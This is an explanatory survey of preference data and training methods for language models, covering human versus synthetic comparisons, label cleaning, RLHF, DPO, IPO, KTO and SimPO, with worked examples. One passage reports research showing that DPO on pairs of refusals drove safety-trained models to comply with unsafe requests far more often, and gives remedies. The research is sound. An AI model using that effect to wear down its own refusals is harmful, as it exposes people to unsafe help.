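A judge can only choose between the answers it receives, and a vague or incomplete prompt may not produce a good one. *Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, 2026) sorted 1,500 UltraFeedback prompts by quality and sampled several answers to each from Llama 3 8B. Clearer prompts raised the reward model scores of both the best and the worst answers. The policy then has a better answer to learn from, and the comparison is less trivial because the worst answer is not as bad.

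The researchers then tried to repair the weak prompts. The model in training wrote two answers to each prompt, and a reward model scored them. If the lower score fell below a threshold, GPT-4o rated the prompt on seven criteria, including clarity, completeness and whether anyone could answer it, and rewrote it to fix the faults. The model in training answered the new version, and the cycle could repeat up to three times. The same reward model then marked one answer as chosen.

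They used 32,000 prompts and trained with DPO, starting from the same SFT model in each case. The Llama model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 7.5% before DPO, 11.9% after DPO with the original prompts and 18.8% after DPO with the repaired ones. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 8.3%, 13.0% and 14.6%. Simpler changes to the Llama data did worse than leaving the prompts alone. Filtering out low-reward examples gave a win rate of 9.0%, and paraphrasing the prompts without any diagnosis gave 9.8%.

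Part of the improvement may reflect the reward model's particular preferences, since it both selected prompts for repair and labeled the answers. When a different reward model supplied the labels, the repair raised Llama's win rate less, from 11.7% to 13.9%. Human checkers found that 88.4% of the new prompts kept the original's core intent, so the rewriting also changed some tasks. The gains were less consistent when the researchers repaired prompts during online training, in which the model keeps generating new answers.

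Repair is cheap, at about a quarter of a cent per prompt, but it improved only the prompts and left the judging unchanged. The experiment doesn't show whether SFT on the answers to the repaired prompts would have helped as much as DPO did.

### What a fixed budget buys

Most earlier studies of human and synthetic comparisons used the same number of each, which ignores the main advantage of synthetic comparisons, their lower cost. Banerjee and colleagues instead gave each kind the same budget in dollars. They trained three base models (Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B) for helpfulness and for summarization.

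To make the synthetic data, they had an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model write requests in the voice of randomly chosen people, with two answers to each. Qwen3-32B picked the better answer by the vote of 32 described above. For the human data, they used HelpSteer3, in which annotators compared assistants' answers under written guidelines; SHP, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit; and OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries from 2020. They trained each model with SFT on the chosen answers, then with DPO on the pairs.

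The researchers priced a human comparison at $1.30, based on an Anthropic project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000. A synthetic comparison cost about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summarization. Judging accounted for nearly all of the synthetic cost. Only $16 of the $1,068 spent on the helpfulness data went to writing the requests and answers. If the judge had voted once on each pair instead of 32 times, a pair would have cost about a twentieth of a cent.

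The win rates also come from a language model. For each of 2,048 test prompts, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b compared the trained model's answer with a chosen answer from a human dataset. Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness, for example, reached 87.6% but fell to 79.4% when the budget rose to $1,000, and more of its answers broke off mid-sentence.

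A budget of $100 to $1,000 buys only 76 to 769 human comparisons, which had little effect on helpfulness. At $13,000, which buys 10,000 comparisons, HelpSteer3 overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. The researchers describe the difference in budget as roughly a hundredfold, but $13,000 is about 30 to 65 times the $200 to $400 at which synthetic data already did well. HelpSteer3 could also overtake synthetic data for Llama and Qwen at a lower budget, because the researchers tested nothing between $1,000 and $13,000 on this task.

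On summarization, training on human data never worked as well as training on synthetic data. Llama's best win rate was 72% with synthetic data and 59% with human data. Qwen could already summarize before training, with a win rate of 41%. Its win rate fell to 20% after 230 human comparisons, recovered to 42% after 6,000 and reached 53% after 12,000, which cost $15,600.

The researchers tested their scoring judge by having two team members label 50 results per task. On helpfulness, the two people agreed with each other 80% of the time, and the judge agreed with each person 72% and 76% of the time. On summarization, the two people agreed 60% of the time, and the judge agreed with each person 78% and 66% of the time. The judge was about as reliable as another person, though 50 results is a small sample. The check doesn't rule out a bias towards models trained on another language model's preferences.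 A preference for longer answers is unlikely to explain the scores, because training on synthetic data produced much shorter answers, averaging 82 tokens on helpfulness, compared with 288 after training on HelpSteer3.

A more serious problem with treating this as a comparison of human and LLM judges is that the two datasets also contained different answers. A modern instruction-tuned model wrote the synthetic ones, while the human summarization data contained summaries from 2020. Since each run began with SFT on the chosen answers, some of the advantage of synthetic data probably came from better demonstrations. Isolating the effect of the judge would require people and a language model to label the same pairs. The experiment does show which kind of data a developer with $400 should buy.

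It also shows how much human sources can differ. Training on SHP left every model below its untrained baseline, even when the researchers used only four question-and-answer forums and pairs with a large difference in votes. Reddit votes depend on humor and early visibility as well as helpfulness, and forum comments don't read like an assistant's answers. Combining sources didn't help much either. When 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget went to human data, the mixtures generally did worse than the better of the two sources alone.

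### A case where human labels taught more

LLMAdBench provides contrary evidence, because people and language models judged the same pairs. Ai and colleagues placed an advertisement in 258 chatbot conversations, in one of four positions ranging from before the answer to after it. People compared every pair of positions on six questions, such as which version read more naturally and which they preferred overall. They did this both with and without a label marking the advertisement as sponsored, making 18,576 judgments in total.

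Each judge had to predict whether a person had chosen the first version, the second or a tie. With only a prompt, the eight leading models were right between 44% and 50% of the time. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, started at 40% for labeled advertisements and 37% for unlabeled ones. After DPO training on the human comparisons, it reached 51% and 56% on conversations it had not seen, better than any of the eight models or their majority vote.

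Nearly all of the larger models preferred to put the advertisement after the answer, whether or not it was labeled. People agreed when it was labeled, but when it wasn't, they preferred it late in the answer itself. Because the models shared this mistake, more votes from them would not have corrected it.

The comparison is uneven because Qwen3-8B was trained on the same task with labels from the same kind of annotator, and the other models were not. The trained model only predicts preferences, and Ai and colleagues did not use it to train a chatbot. Still, the human labels contained information that prompting the leading models did not provide. This is most likely when people's tastes are specific to a product or situation, and less likely for general helpfulness, where LLM judges have been trained on many examples of what people like.

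### Combining people and models

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried to get the accuracy of careful human labels for the price of automatic ones when they built *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a family of reward models. They started with 40 million existing comparisons from more than 40 public sources, sorted them in two stages, and kept 26 million.

In the first, people checked a small set of pairs under a strict protocol. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have code run before judging it. They could consult language models, but had to make the final decision themselves. Language models labeled a larger set, with similar pairs from the human-checked set in the prompt as examples. The team trained a reward model on the machine-labeled pairs and tested it on the human-checked ones. Wherever it was wrong or unsure, they searched the remaining data for similar pairs and labeled those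 next. They retrieved eight similar pairs if the reward model gave the correct choice a probability of 50% or less, but only one if it gave 90%. They repeated this cycle eight times and collected about a million pairs.

The second stage used no new human labels. The team kept a pair if the reward model's preference matched the existing label. Otherwise, language models judged the pair with the help of human-checked examples. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, also filtered the data.

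The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8% on seven tests of choosing the better answer. The best earlier open model in the comparison, which had 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%. The improvement was largest where style was misleading. On the hardest part of one test, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style, accuracy rose from the earlier model's 54% to 86.5%.

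Liu and colleagues tested parts of the first cycle separately to see which mattered. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, while filtering them with people raised it by 2.3. Giving the language models human-checked examples added 0.9 points compared with leaving them out. Another experiment compared ways of using human annotators, starting from a score of 71.0. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score to 71.4. Those who also had notes on the type of task and what a good answer needed raised it to 72.1, and adding search engines and other tools raised it to 74.2. Quick human judgments therefore helped little more than the language models' labels, and most of the benefit came from the extra information and checking.

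This seems to conflict with the success of purely synthetic data in the experiment by Banerjee and colleagues. But Liu and colleagues relabeled existing answers, so their language models supplied only the judgments, whereas the synthetic data in the other experiment also included new answers. The two results are consistent if much of the benefit of synthetic comparisons comes from the answers.

Xia and colleagues use a small set of human labels in a different way, to correct the training loss. Let $\ell$ be the loss on one comparison, $\hat{z}$ the language model's label and $z$ the person's. With $N$ pairs labeled only by the judge and $n$ labeled by both, they minimise:

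$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\hat{z}_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\left[\ell(\hat{z}_j) - \ell(z_j)\right]$$

The first term is ordinary training on the judge's labels. The second term uses the pairs that also have a human label to estimate how far the judge's labels distort the loss, and subtracts that distortion. The weights $w_j$ adjust for human-labeled answers that came from a different model. If the judge always agrees with people, the second term is zero. The less often the judge disagrees with them, the fewer human labels the correction needs.

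In one test, researchers randomly reversed 40% of the preference labels used to train a small model to write positive film reviews. They restored the correct label for a fifth of the pairs. Ordinary DPO on this data beat the SFT model 84% of the time. The corrected method beat it 93% of the time, and DPO on entirely correct labels 96%. The "human" labels in this test came from GPT-4o mini. More importantly, LLM judges don't make errors at random. A judge that prefers long answers, for example, errs consistently in their favor, and the experiment doesn't show how well the method handles such errors.

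### Cleaning the labels

Many developers start with comparisons that someone else collected, so they can only look for bad ones and remove or correct them. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 methods for doing this on four datasets. Yeh and Li trained Llama 3 8B on each cleaned dataset with SFT and DPO, and compared each resulting model with the same model trained on the original data.

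The table shows results for two ways of finding bad labels. The first asks GPT-4o to score both answers and flags a pair if the rejected answer scores higher. The second flags a pair if most of six public reward models score the rejected answer higher. The flagged pairs can then be removed or have their labels flipped. Each number is the average score that a separate reward model gave the trained model's answers. Scores are comparable only within a row.

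| Dataset | No cleaning | GPT-4o, remove | GPT-4o, flip | Six reward models, remove | Six reward models, flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 6.00 | 6.11 | 5.77 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.19 | 3.99 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.93 | 5.75 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 5.66 | 5.30 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing pairs by a vote of six reward models worked best on every dataset, and removing pairs was better than flipping them in each case shown. GPT-4o, the single judge, often made mistakes when both answers were similar in quality. If both gave harmful advice, for instance, it still had to score one higher, so about half of such pairs stayed in the dataset. The six reward models tended to disagree on these pairs, which made removal more likely. Even when GPT-4o judged a separate comparison between the trained models, its own cleaning usually did worse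 than the vote.

Flipping a pair's label doesn't help when the label wasn't the problem. Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs that the reward models had flagged in HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Neither answer to such a prompt is worth learning from. Lee and colleagues repaired prompts of this kind instead of discarding them.

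Flipping did help Liu and colleagues, however. They reversed the labels on the 14 million pairs that Skywork-Reward-V2's filters had rejected and added these pairs to the training data, which raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average from 85.8% to 88.6%. Their filters relied on human-checked examples and may have identified wrong labels more accurately than Yeh and Li did. Liu and colleagues were also training a reward model, which only has to pick the better of two answers. Yeh and Li trained a model to write answers, starting with SFT on the chosen ones, so each flipped pair with two bad answers gave it a bad answer to imitate.

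## Training a model on comparisons

Developers can train a model on comparisons in two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, they fit a reward model to the comparisons and then train the language model, called the policy, to score well on it. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. Both methods make the same assumption about how people choose between two answers, and under ideal conditions they produce the same policy.

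### From choices to scores

That assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns paired comparisons into ratings, much as chess ratings summarise the results of games. Every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x, y)$, and the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

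The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Developers observe only the choices, so they train a reward model $r_\phi$ to assign scores that make those choices probable. For a pair with chosen answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

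Suppose the reward model gives the friendly message to the neighbour a score of 1.2 and the stiff one 0.4. The difference of 0.8 implies a 0.69 probability that a rater prefers the friendly message. The loss is 0.37 if the rater chose the friendly message and 1.17 if the rater chose the stiff one. The size of the correction to the scores equals the probability the reward model gave to the message the rater rejected, so it is also larger when the rater chose the stiff message (0.69) than when the rater chose the friendly one (0.31).

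The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both would not change it. A score of 1.2 therefore has no meaning by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores from InstructGPT's reward model so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" describes a reward model built from a model already trained on demonstrations. The researchers replaced its last layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for the 175-billion-parameter policy, because it saved computation and training a larger reward model could be unstable. For each ranking of several answers, they averaged the loss over all the pairs, so a ranking of nine answers counted no more than a ranking of four.

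### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Once developers have a reward model, they train the policy $\pi_\theta$ to maximise:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r_\phi(x, y) - \beta\, \rho_\theta(x, y) \big]$$

$$\text{where} \quad \rho_\theta(x, y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The average is over prompts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and answers the policy generates. The first term is the reward model's score. The second contains the log-ratio $\rho_\theta$, which compares the answer's probability under the policy with its probability under the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy from before this stage. Averaged over the policy's answers, the log-ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The coefficient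 $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and an answer's log-probability has risen from -45 to -35, the penalty is 1, so the change raises the objective only if the answer scores more than 1 point above the alternatives.

Without the penalty, the best policy would give all its probability to the highest-scoring answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons to prevent this. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those in its training data, and a policy that drifts far from the reference model will write other kinds. Without the penalty, the policy can also lose variety and collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, add that maximising the score alone may sacrifice qualities such as grammatical text, which a reward model trained on fluent answers may not have learned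 to check for.

Developers can't maximise this objective by ordinary gradient descent through the score, because writing an answer involves choosing discrete tokens. PPO, the usual algorithm in early RLHF, works by trial and error instead. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. A further network, the value model, estimates at each token how well an answer would score on average from that point. The difference between the actual and expected result is the token's advantage $A$. If $q$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote it, PPO maximises:

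$$\min\big(q A,\; \text{clip}(q, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Clipping limits how far each round of updates moves the policy from its recent version. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, for example, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage by more than 20% doesn't improve the objective further until the policy generates new answers. The KL penalty limits the policy's total drift from the reference model.

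InstructGPT's training applied the KL penalty at every token and initialized the value model from the reward model. The final model's objective also had a third term, $\gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\log \pi_\theta(x)]$, computed over ordinary pretraining text. Mixing in this text recovered much of the performance the model had lost on public benchmarks. This method needs a policy, a reference model, a reward model and a value model, and the policy must generate text throughout training.

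### Removing the reward model

DPO avoids most of this machinery. Rafailov and colleagues started from the same penalised objective and asked which policy would maximise it if the policy could assign any probabilities at all. For a single prompt and a score $r$, they could rewrite the objective by moving the score inside the logarithm, a step that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook, also sets out:

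$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$$\text{where} \quad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over every possible answer, a normalizing constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on the policy $\pi$, the only way to increase the objective is to reduce the KL divergence, which is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its score.

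Suppose the reference model is three times as likely to write the stiff message as the friendly one, and the scores are again 0.4 and 1.2. With $\beta = 1$, the odds of the friendly message relative to the stiff one are multiplied by $e^{0.8} \approx 2.2$, which leaves it slightly less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, they are multiplied by $e^{8} \approx 3{,}000$, which makes it about 1,000 times as likely. Under this objective, comparisons only change the odds among answers that the reference model could already write, and an answer that starts with almost no probability needs an enormous score to become common.

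The formula is no use for generating text directly, because nobody can sum over every possible answer to find $Z(x)$. But taking logarithms and solving for the score gives:

$$r(x, y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Any score is thus equivalent to a log-ratio between the best policy for that score and the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their scores. The two $\beta \log Z(x)$ terms cancel. Rafailov and colleagues then replaced the unknown best policy with the policy in training, which leaves the DPO loss:

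$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\, \rho_\theta(x, y_w) - \beta\, \rho_\theta(x, y_l)$$

Here $\rho_\theta$ is the log-ratio from the KL penalty, so this is the reward-model loss with $\beta$ times the policy's log-ratios in place of scores. The loss uses four probabilities, one for each answer under each model. Computing each one takes a single pass over an existing answer, so training doesn't require generating text from the policy.

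Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training raises the chosen answer's log-probability from -42 to -40 and lowers the rejected answer's from -45 to -50. The log-ratios are 2 and -5, so the margin $m$ is $0.1 \times 2 - 0.1 \times (-5) = 0.7$. The preference probability is $\sigma(0.7) = 0.67$ and the loss is 0.40. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69 for every pair, even pairs like this one where the model already gave the chosen answer a higher probability.

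In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled the sentiment of film reviews better than PPO and did at least as well in summarization and single-turn dialogue. The two methods have the same ideal solution, but they can produce different policies in practice, partly because PPO trains on new answers and DPO on a fixed set. DPO also works only with preference data, whereas methods like PPO can use any reward, including a program's check of a final answer, as *Reinforcement Learning* points out.

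### How a DPO update differs from an SFT update

The difference between learning from demonstrations and learning from comparisons is easiest to see in the gradients, which determine how each example changes the model's parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

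Training moves against the gradient, so the only direct effect of an SFT update is to make the example answer more probable. A DPO update contains the same term for the chosen answer and subtracts the matching term for the rejected one. If both answers open with the same sentence, the two terms for that sentence cancel exactly, and only the parts that differ contribute to the update. SFT would also train the model on the opening sentence.

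The factor $\sigma(-m)$ gives more weight to pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order. It is 0.5 for every pair at the start of training. In the worked example, where the margin has reached 0.7, it has fallen to 0.33. A pair with a margin of -0.7 would have a weight of 0.67, and one with a margin of 5 would have a weight below 0.01, so it would have little further effect on training. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate and produce poor text.

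"The wrong way round" here means relative to the reference model, so DPO can succeed while the policy still favours rejected answers. Suppose the reference model gives a chosen answer a log-probability of -60 and a rejected one -50, and training moves them to -58 and -53. The margin is 0.5 and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.47, but the rejected answer is still about 150 times as likely as the chosen one. This is common in practice. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, checked DPO-trained models on their own training pairs and found that the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of them.

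### When the chosen answer also becomes less probable

A DPO update pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, but the loss depends only on the gap between the two. The gap can also widen when both log-probabilities fall, as long as that of the rejected answer falls further. The table extends the worked example with $\beta = 0.1$.

| | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Margin | Preference probability | Loss |
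|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | -42 | -45 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | -40 | -50 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Both fall | -46 | -57 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 |

The last row has the lowest loss, although the model is about 55 times less likely to write the chosen answer than before training.

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) records a case in which the chosen answers became less likely during training. The researchers trained GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, on 100 pairs from Anthropic's preference data. Between the first and the thousandth pass, the average log-probability of the chosen answers fell from -247 to -308, while that of the rejected answers fell from -259 to -437. Developers would use far fewer than a thousand passes over 100 pairs, but the average for the chosen answers had already fallen to -281 by the hundredth pass.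 *ACPO* (2026) describes a milder version in models that process images and text, where the chosen answers became more likely early in DPO training and then steadily less likely.

The lost probability goes to other answers, and the chosen and rejected answers don't determine which ones. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called this effect likelihood displacement and studied it in the simplest setting they could construct. They used SFT to train three models on one-word answers to prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, then ran DPO on a single prompt with one pair of words. In every configuration, the probability of the chosen word dropped by at least 0.21 at some point in training.

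Sometimes the drop did no harm. When the researchers trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went to variants such as "yes". The results were worse when the two words had similar meanings. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

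This happens because of how a language model scores its next token. The network summarises the text so far in a list of numbers, its hidden state, and multiplies it by another list for each token in the vocabulary. A DPO update on a one-word pair moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen word's list minus the rejected word's list. In an invented example, each word's list has two numbers, one for agreement and one for how ordinary the word is as a reply: (2, 1) for "Yes", (-1, 1) for "No" and (-2, 0) for "Never". "No" minus "Never" is (1, 1). A step in that direction raises the score of "Yes" by 3, leaves "No" unchanged and lowers "Never" by 2. "Never" expresses stronger disagreement than "No", so the step moves towards agreement, and "Yes" is further in that direction than "No".

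For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of how likely a pair is to cause displacement. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the model's hidden states over the chosen and rejected answers:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

A higher value means that the model represents the two answers more similarly. They trained three models on groups of 512 pairs with low, medium and high values. The chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher values, and gained probability in the groups with the lowest values. Simpler measures, such as the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict the effect.

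The same researchers then tested whether displacement could undo safety training. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each unsafe request in a set and marked refusals as better than compliance. The model already refused most of these requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, and a second model chose between them. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on test prompts. Training had penalised one refusal in favour of another, and the probability had moved to answers that complied.

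Two remedies prevented the fall. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity raised refusal rates above their starting point. Adding an SFT term to the loss, to raise the chosen answer's probability directly, improved refusal rates less. A loss with both terms combines the strengths of demonstrations and comparisons, since the SFT term keeps the chosen answer likely while the DPO term makes it more likely relative to the rejected one.

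These experiments used small models and pairs that were unusually prone to the problem. Razin and colleagues note that DPO regularly improves general instruction following, so displacement must often be harmless in that setting. The broad gains of Olmo 3's Instruct models after DPO are consistent with this. Still, a falling loss doesn't show that the model is becoming more likely to write the answers people chose, so developers have to track the log-probability of those answers separately to find out.

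### Three changes to the loss

**IPO.** Identity preference optimization addresses DPO's tendency to push unanimous preferences too far. If raters always prefer one answer, the Bradley-Terry model fits their choices perfectly only when the score difference is infinite, and the best policy then never writes the rejected answer, whatever the value of $\beta$. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that this happens easily with real data. Most pairs have one label, so every preference looks unanimous even if 20% of people would have chosen differently. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

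$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\rho_\theta(x, y_w) - \rho_\theta(x, y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, IPO's target for the difference in log-ratios is 5. The difference in the worked example is 7, so IPO would reduce it while DPO would keep increasing it. If 80% of many raters preferred the chosen answer, IPO would settle at a difference of 3 and DPO at about 14. At 99%, they would settle at 4.9 and 46. RLHF has less of this problem because reward models in practice never reach infinite scores. But IPO doesn't prevent displacement. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that IPO controls the ratio between the two answers without keeping either close to the reference model, and Razin and colleagues found the same displacement with IPO as with DPO.

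**KTO.** Kahneman-Tversky optimization trains on single answers labeled good or bad, such as by a user's thumbs up or down, rather than on pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues based it on prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point. With equal weights for both kinds of answer, the loss is $1 - \sigma(\beta(\rho_\theta(x, y) - z_0))$ for a good answer and $1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - \rho_\theta(x, y)))$ for a bad one. The reference point $z_0$ estimates how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference model, so raising the probability of good and bad answers alike brings no benefit. If $z_0$ is 0, the two answers in the worked example have losses of 0.45 and 0.38. The gradient shrinks both for answers the policy gets right and for those it gets very wrong, which protects against mislabeled data but can also leave hard examples unlearned.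 Trained from the same SFT model on the UltraFeedback comparisons, KTO scored 53.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and DPO scored 40.0%. KTO still scored 50.0% with only one answer from each pair, which suggests that much of the benefit of comparisons may come from knowing which answers are bad rather than from seeing two side by side.

**SimPO.** Meng and colleagues wanted the training loss to match the way a model generates text, which involves no reference model. SimPO (simple preference optimization) therefore scores each answer by its average log-probability per token under the policy alone:

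$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen answer's score should exceed the rejected one's. Suppose the chosen answer in the worked example has 20 tokens and the rejected one 25. Their log-probabilities of -40 and -50 both average -2 per token, so SimPO gives them equal scores. With $\gamma = 1$, the loss is 1.31 and training still pushes the scores apart strongly, although DPO has already achieved a margin of 0.7. Dividing by length matters because long answers have lower total log-probabilities, and without it Meng and colleagues' models drifted towards longer, worse text. SimPO needs no reference model, which saves memory and computation, but it also has no KL penalty. Meng and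 colleagues found that the policy stayed close to its starting point anyway, which they attribute partly to small update steps and varied data.

They also ran all four losses on the same pairs, adjusting the settings for each. The table shows win rates for Mistral 7B on two chat tests with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. The Base models learned from UltraFeedback's existing answers, and the Instruct models learned from answers they generated themselves. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are adjusted for answer length.

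| Training | AlpacaEval 2, Base | AlpacaEval 2, Instruct | Arena-Hard, Base | Arena-Hard, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 | 17.1 | 1.3 | 12.6 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 10.4 | 16.3 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 7.5 | 16.2 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 24.5 | 5.6 | 17.9 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 16.6 | 21.0 |

SimPO did best of the four in every column, but its own developers ran the test, and another loss without a reference model, CPO, reached 22.6 on Arena-Hard with the Instruct model. KTO trailed DPO on three of the four measures, despite its large lead in mathematics in the experiment by Ethayarajh and colleagues. They had also found that KTO works best with update steps two to ten times as large as DPO's, so the result of a comparison can depend on such settings as well as on the losses. Changing the data can matter as much as changing the loss. Using a stronger reward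 model to choose the pairs improved the results considerably, as repairing weak prompts did for Lee and colleagues.

### When raters disagree for a reason

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each answer has one true score for everyone. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that this implies each rater perceives the true scores with some personal bias, and the difference between the biases on two answers is drawn at random from the same distribution for every rater and prompt. Disagreement is then noise that averages out with enough labels. The assumption fails when raters disagree systematically because they want different things.

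Suppose people compare a short, a medium and a long explanation of how mortgages work. Sixty percent rank them short, medium, long. The other 40% want detail and rank them medium, long, short. The short explanation then beats each of the others 60% of the time, and the medium one always beats the long one. No set of scores can reproduce these figures, because the medium explanation would have to score infinitely higher than the long one to beat it every time.

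A reward model trained on such data still produces scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, these scores rank answers by Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the others in the comparison set. The medium explanation has a Borda count of 0.70, the short one 0.60 and the long one 0.20. The reward model would therefore rank the medium explanation first, although most people prefer the short one to the medium one.

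That may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks the medium explanation last. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, and that critics fault it for rewarding blandness. But developers adopt this voting rule without choosing it, and apparently minor decisions change the outcome. If the developers had not sampled a long explanation, the short one would have come first. It would also have come first if they had reduced the votes on each pair to a majority label before training, as many do. Halpern and colleagues show that using majority labels amounts to a different voting rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests an answer wins.

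Comparisons also leave out how much a choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and slightly prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Training on their comparisons would teach the chatbot not to mention the grant, which would benefit the majority only a little but greatly harm the students who need it.

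DPO has the same weakness, because its loss comes from the same model of preference. Winata and colleagues note that IPO does not rely on the Bradley-Terry assumption. However, it maximises the average probability that an answer beats others from the dataset, which is again a Borda count when raters see the answers equally often. IPO therefore avoids the infinite scores but does not settle whose preferences should prevail.

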